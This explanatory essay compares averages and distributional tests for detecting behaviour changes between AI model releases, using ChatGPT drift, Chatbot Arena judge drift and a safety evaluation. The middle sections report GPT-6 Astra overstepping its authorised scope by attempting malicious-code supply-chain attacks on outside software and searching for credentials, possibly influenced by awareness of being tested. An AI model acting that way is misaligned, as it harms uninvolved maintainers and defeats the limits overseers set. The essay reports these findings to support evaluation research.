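Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Leshin and colleagues, the paper found shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. It matters historically because it established that a model can change while its name stays the same. But because accuracy shifted, it does not show a change that averages missed.

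Accuracy and formatting can also be hard to separate. If a scorer runs a program exactly as the model returns it, a version that starts putting formatting marks around its code will appear unable to program. Reading a few failed answers, or removing the marks and scoring again, would show whether the code itself had got worse.

#### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The people who judge a model can change too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A visitor can prefer either answer, call a tie or say both are bad. They selected 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

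In a simple model of a vote, the visitor perceives the two answers' quality as q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r for an acceptable answer. The visitor rejects both if max(q₁, q₂) < r, and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities of 5 and 7. With a threshold of 6, the visitor chooses the second answer. If the threshold rises to 8, the visitor rejects both, although neither answer has changed and the second is still better.

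The votes followed this pattern. Each row compares votes on the same pair of models over time:

| Measure | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Votes for "both are bad" | +1.71 |
| Votes for "both are bad", January to August 2024 | +1.91 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that chose a winner, January to August 2024 | 0.00 |
| "Both are bad", pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | +1.41 |
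| "Both are bad", easy English prompts with one turn | +1.30 |
| "Both are bad", votes by the same visitor | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", visitors' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, that share was about the same at the end as at the start, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

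The evidence that people became harsher judges of unchanged models is strong, though it has limits. Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation, but the trend hardly changed when the researchers controlled for language, subject matter and difficulty, and it also appeared on easy prompts. The records contain no text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical prompts. They identified visitors by network address, which several people can share. They also can't tell from the data whether people demanded better answers or noticed more flaws.

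Comparing distributions does not protect against changes in the judges. During 2024, the stronger model's average share of decisive votes stayed flat while the distribution over the four kinds of vote shifted considerably, even though the models had not changed. This shift could be mistaken for a change in the models that the average missed. An evaluator who compared last year's ratings of the baseline with this year's ratings of the new version could therefore get a very small p-value for a shift that came from the judges.

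Old reference answers can reveal such drift. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of eighteen frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the common trend from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that trend, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If, over the same months, rejections of a company's model rise by 10 points and rejections of fixed reference models rise by 7, only 3 points need another explanation. Asking people to rate the same saved answers again would be a stricter check, because it would also keep the prompts fixed.

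### A difference that one targeted rate revealed

The strongest recent example of a behaviour difference between two releases came from an average. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models for the UK AI Security Institute. They gave the models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and recorded how often each model tried to insert malicious code into outside software that the task did not permit it to target. They had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

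GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios, so its figure is less certain.

The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Even if the five runs of each scenario counted as only one run, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

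The choice of scenarios could have biased the comparison, because ten of the 100 were the ones in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. But even if every run of those ten had ended in an attack, Astra's overall rate of 29.2% would mean a rate of about 21% on the other 90, three times the highest rate Sol could have had on them.

How often Astra acted against outside targets depended heavily on its instructions. In the ten selected scenarios, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. Souly and colleagues also think that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have driven some of its behaviour.

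By contrast, OpenAI found that Astra was on average better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. These findings can all be correct, because one set of tests focused on a rare situation likely to provoke attacks and another covered mostly ordinary work. Comparing full distributions would not remove the disagreement, since distributions also depend on the prompts.

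Both sets of tests also contain differences that the main rate leaves out. According to Socket, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, although its flag total was lower. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra had a higher attack rate than the two older models. That rate does not show that Astra also asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked.

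### Whether more averages would do as well

The best rival to distributional methods is a longer list of averages. An evaluator could measure refusals, hedging, answer length, formatting errors and a hundred other behaviours separately. The example of two versions that both average 0.725 shows how well this can work. The table gives the number of answers needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level:

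| Test | Answers from each version |
|---|---|
| Average score | No number is enough |
| Share of refusals | 140 |
| Share of hedged answers | 60 |
| All four shares tested separately, with a Bonferroni correction | At most 90 |
| Chi-square test on all four shares together | 70 |

The chi-square test performs only slightly better than the four corrected tests, and a single test on hedged answers performs better than both. Adding irrelevant averages does little to increase the number of answers needed. If hedging were one of 1,000 behaviours and the evaluator corrected for all of them, about 190 answers from each version would still be enough. Most of the work is in thinking of the behaviours and scoring every answer for each one.

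Comparing distributions is also mathematically close to comparing averages. Total variation distance is the largest gap between two distributions in the average of any yes-or-no score, and MMD compares two lists of averages. Once an evaluator knows which answers have changed, a single average can show the difference and is usually easier to explain. For example, the strict and lenient scores that separated the two Llama models are averages.

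A distributional method can find a difference that nobody thought to score. The UK AI Security Institute knew what to measure because models had already carried out similar attacks in earlier incidents. According to Help Net Security, the institute acknowledges that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that earlier models never had. A team checking the facts edited into a Llama model would have had little reason to count references to Albanian politics.

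Some direct evidence supports letting the data determine what to measure. In the study of clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, monitors that learned what to measure from the data detected a known update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. But the fixed monitors still detected it, and a better choice of measure might have closed the gap. Distributional methods can also miss what a targeted test would find. For example, a model trained to assume its user was a woman showed no measurable difference on ordinary prompts.

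A fair comparison between averages and distributional tests would be straightforward to run. One team would plant changes of several kinds and sizes in a model, including some that leave its main score unchanged. Two other teams, neither of which knew the changes, would choose the methods for detecting them, one a list of averages and the other a distributional test. Both would receive the same model answers and the same scoring budget, and would have to keep false alarms below 5% on pairs of identical versions. If the list of averages detected as many changes, most evaluators could do without the more complicated test. If the distributional test detected more, the types of change that only it caught would show evaluators when to use it.
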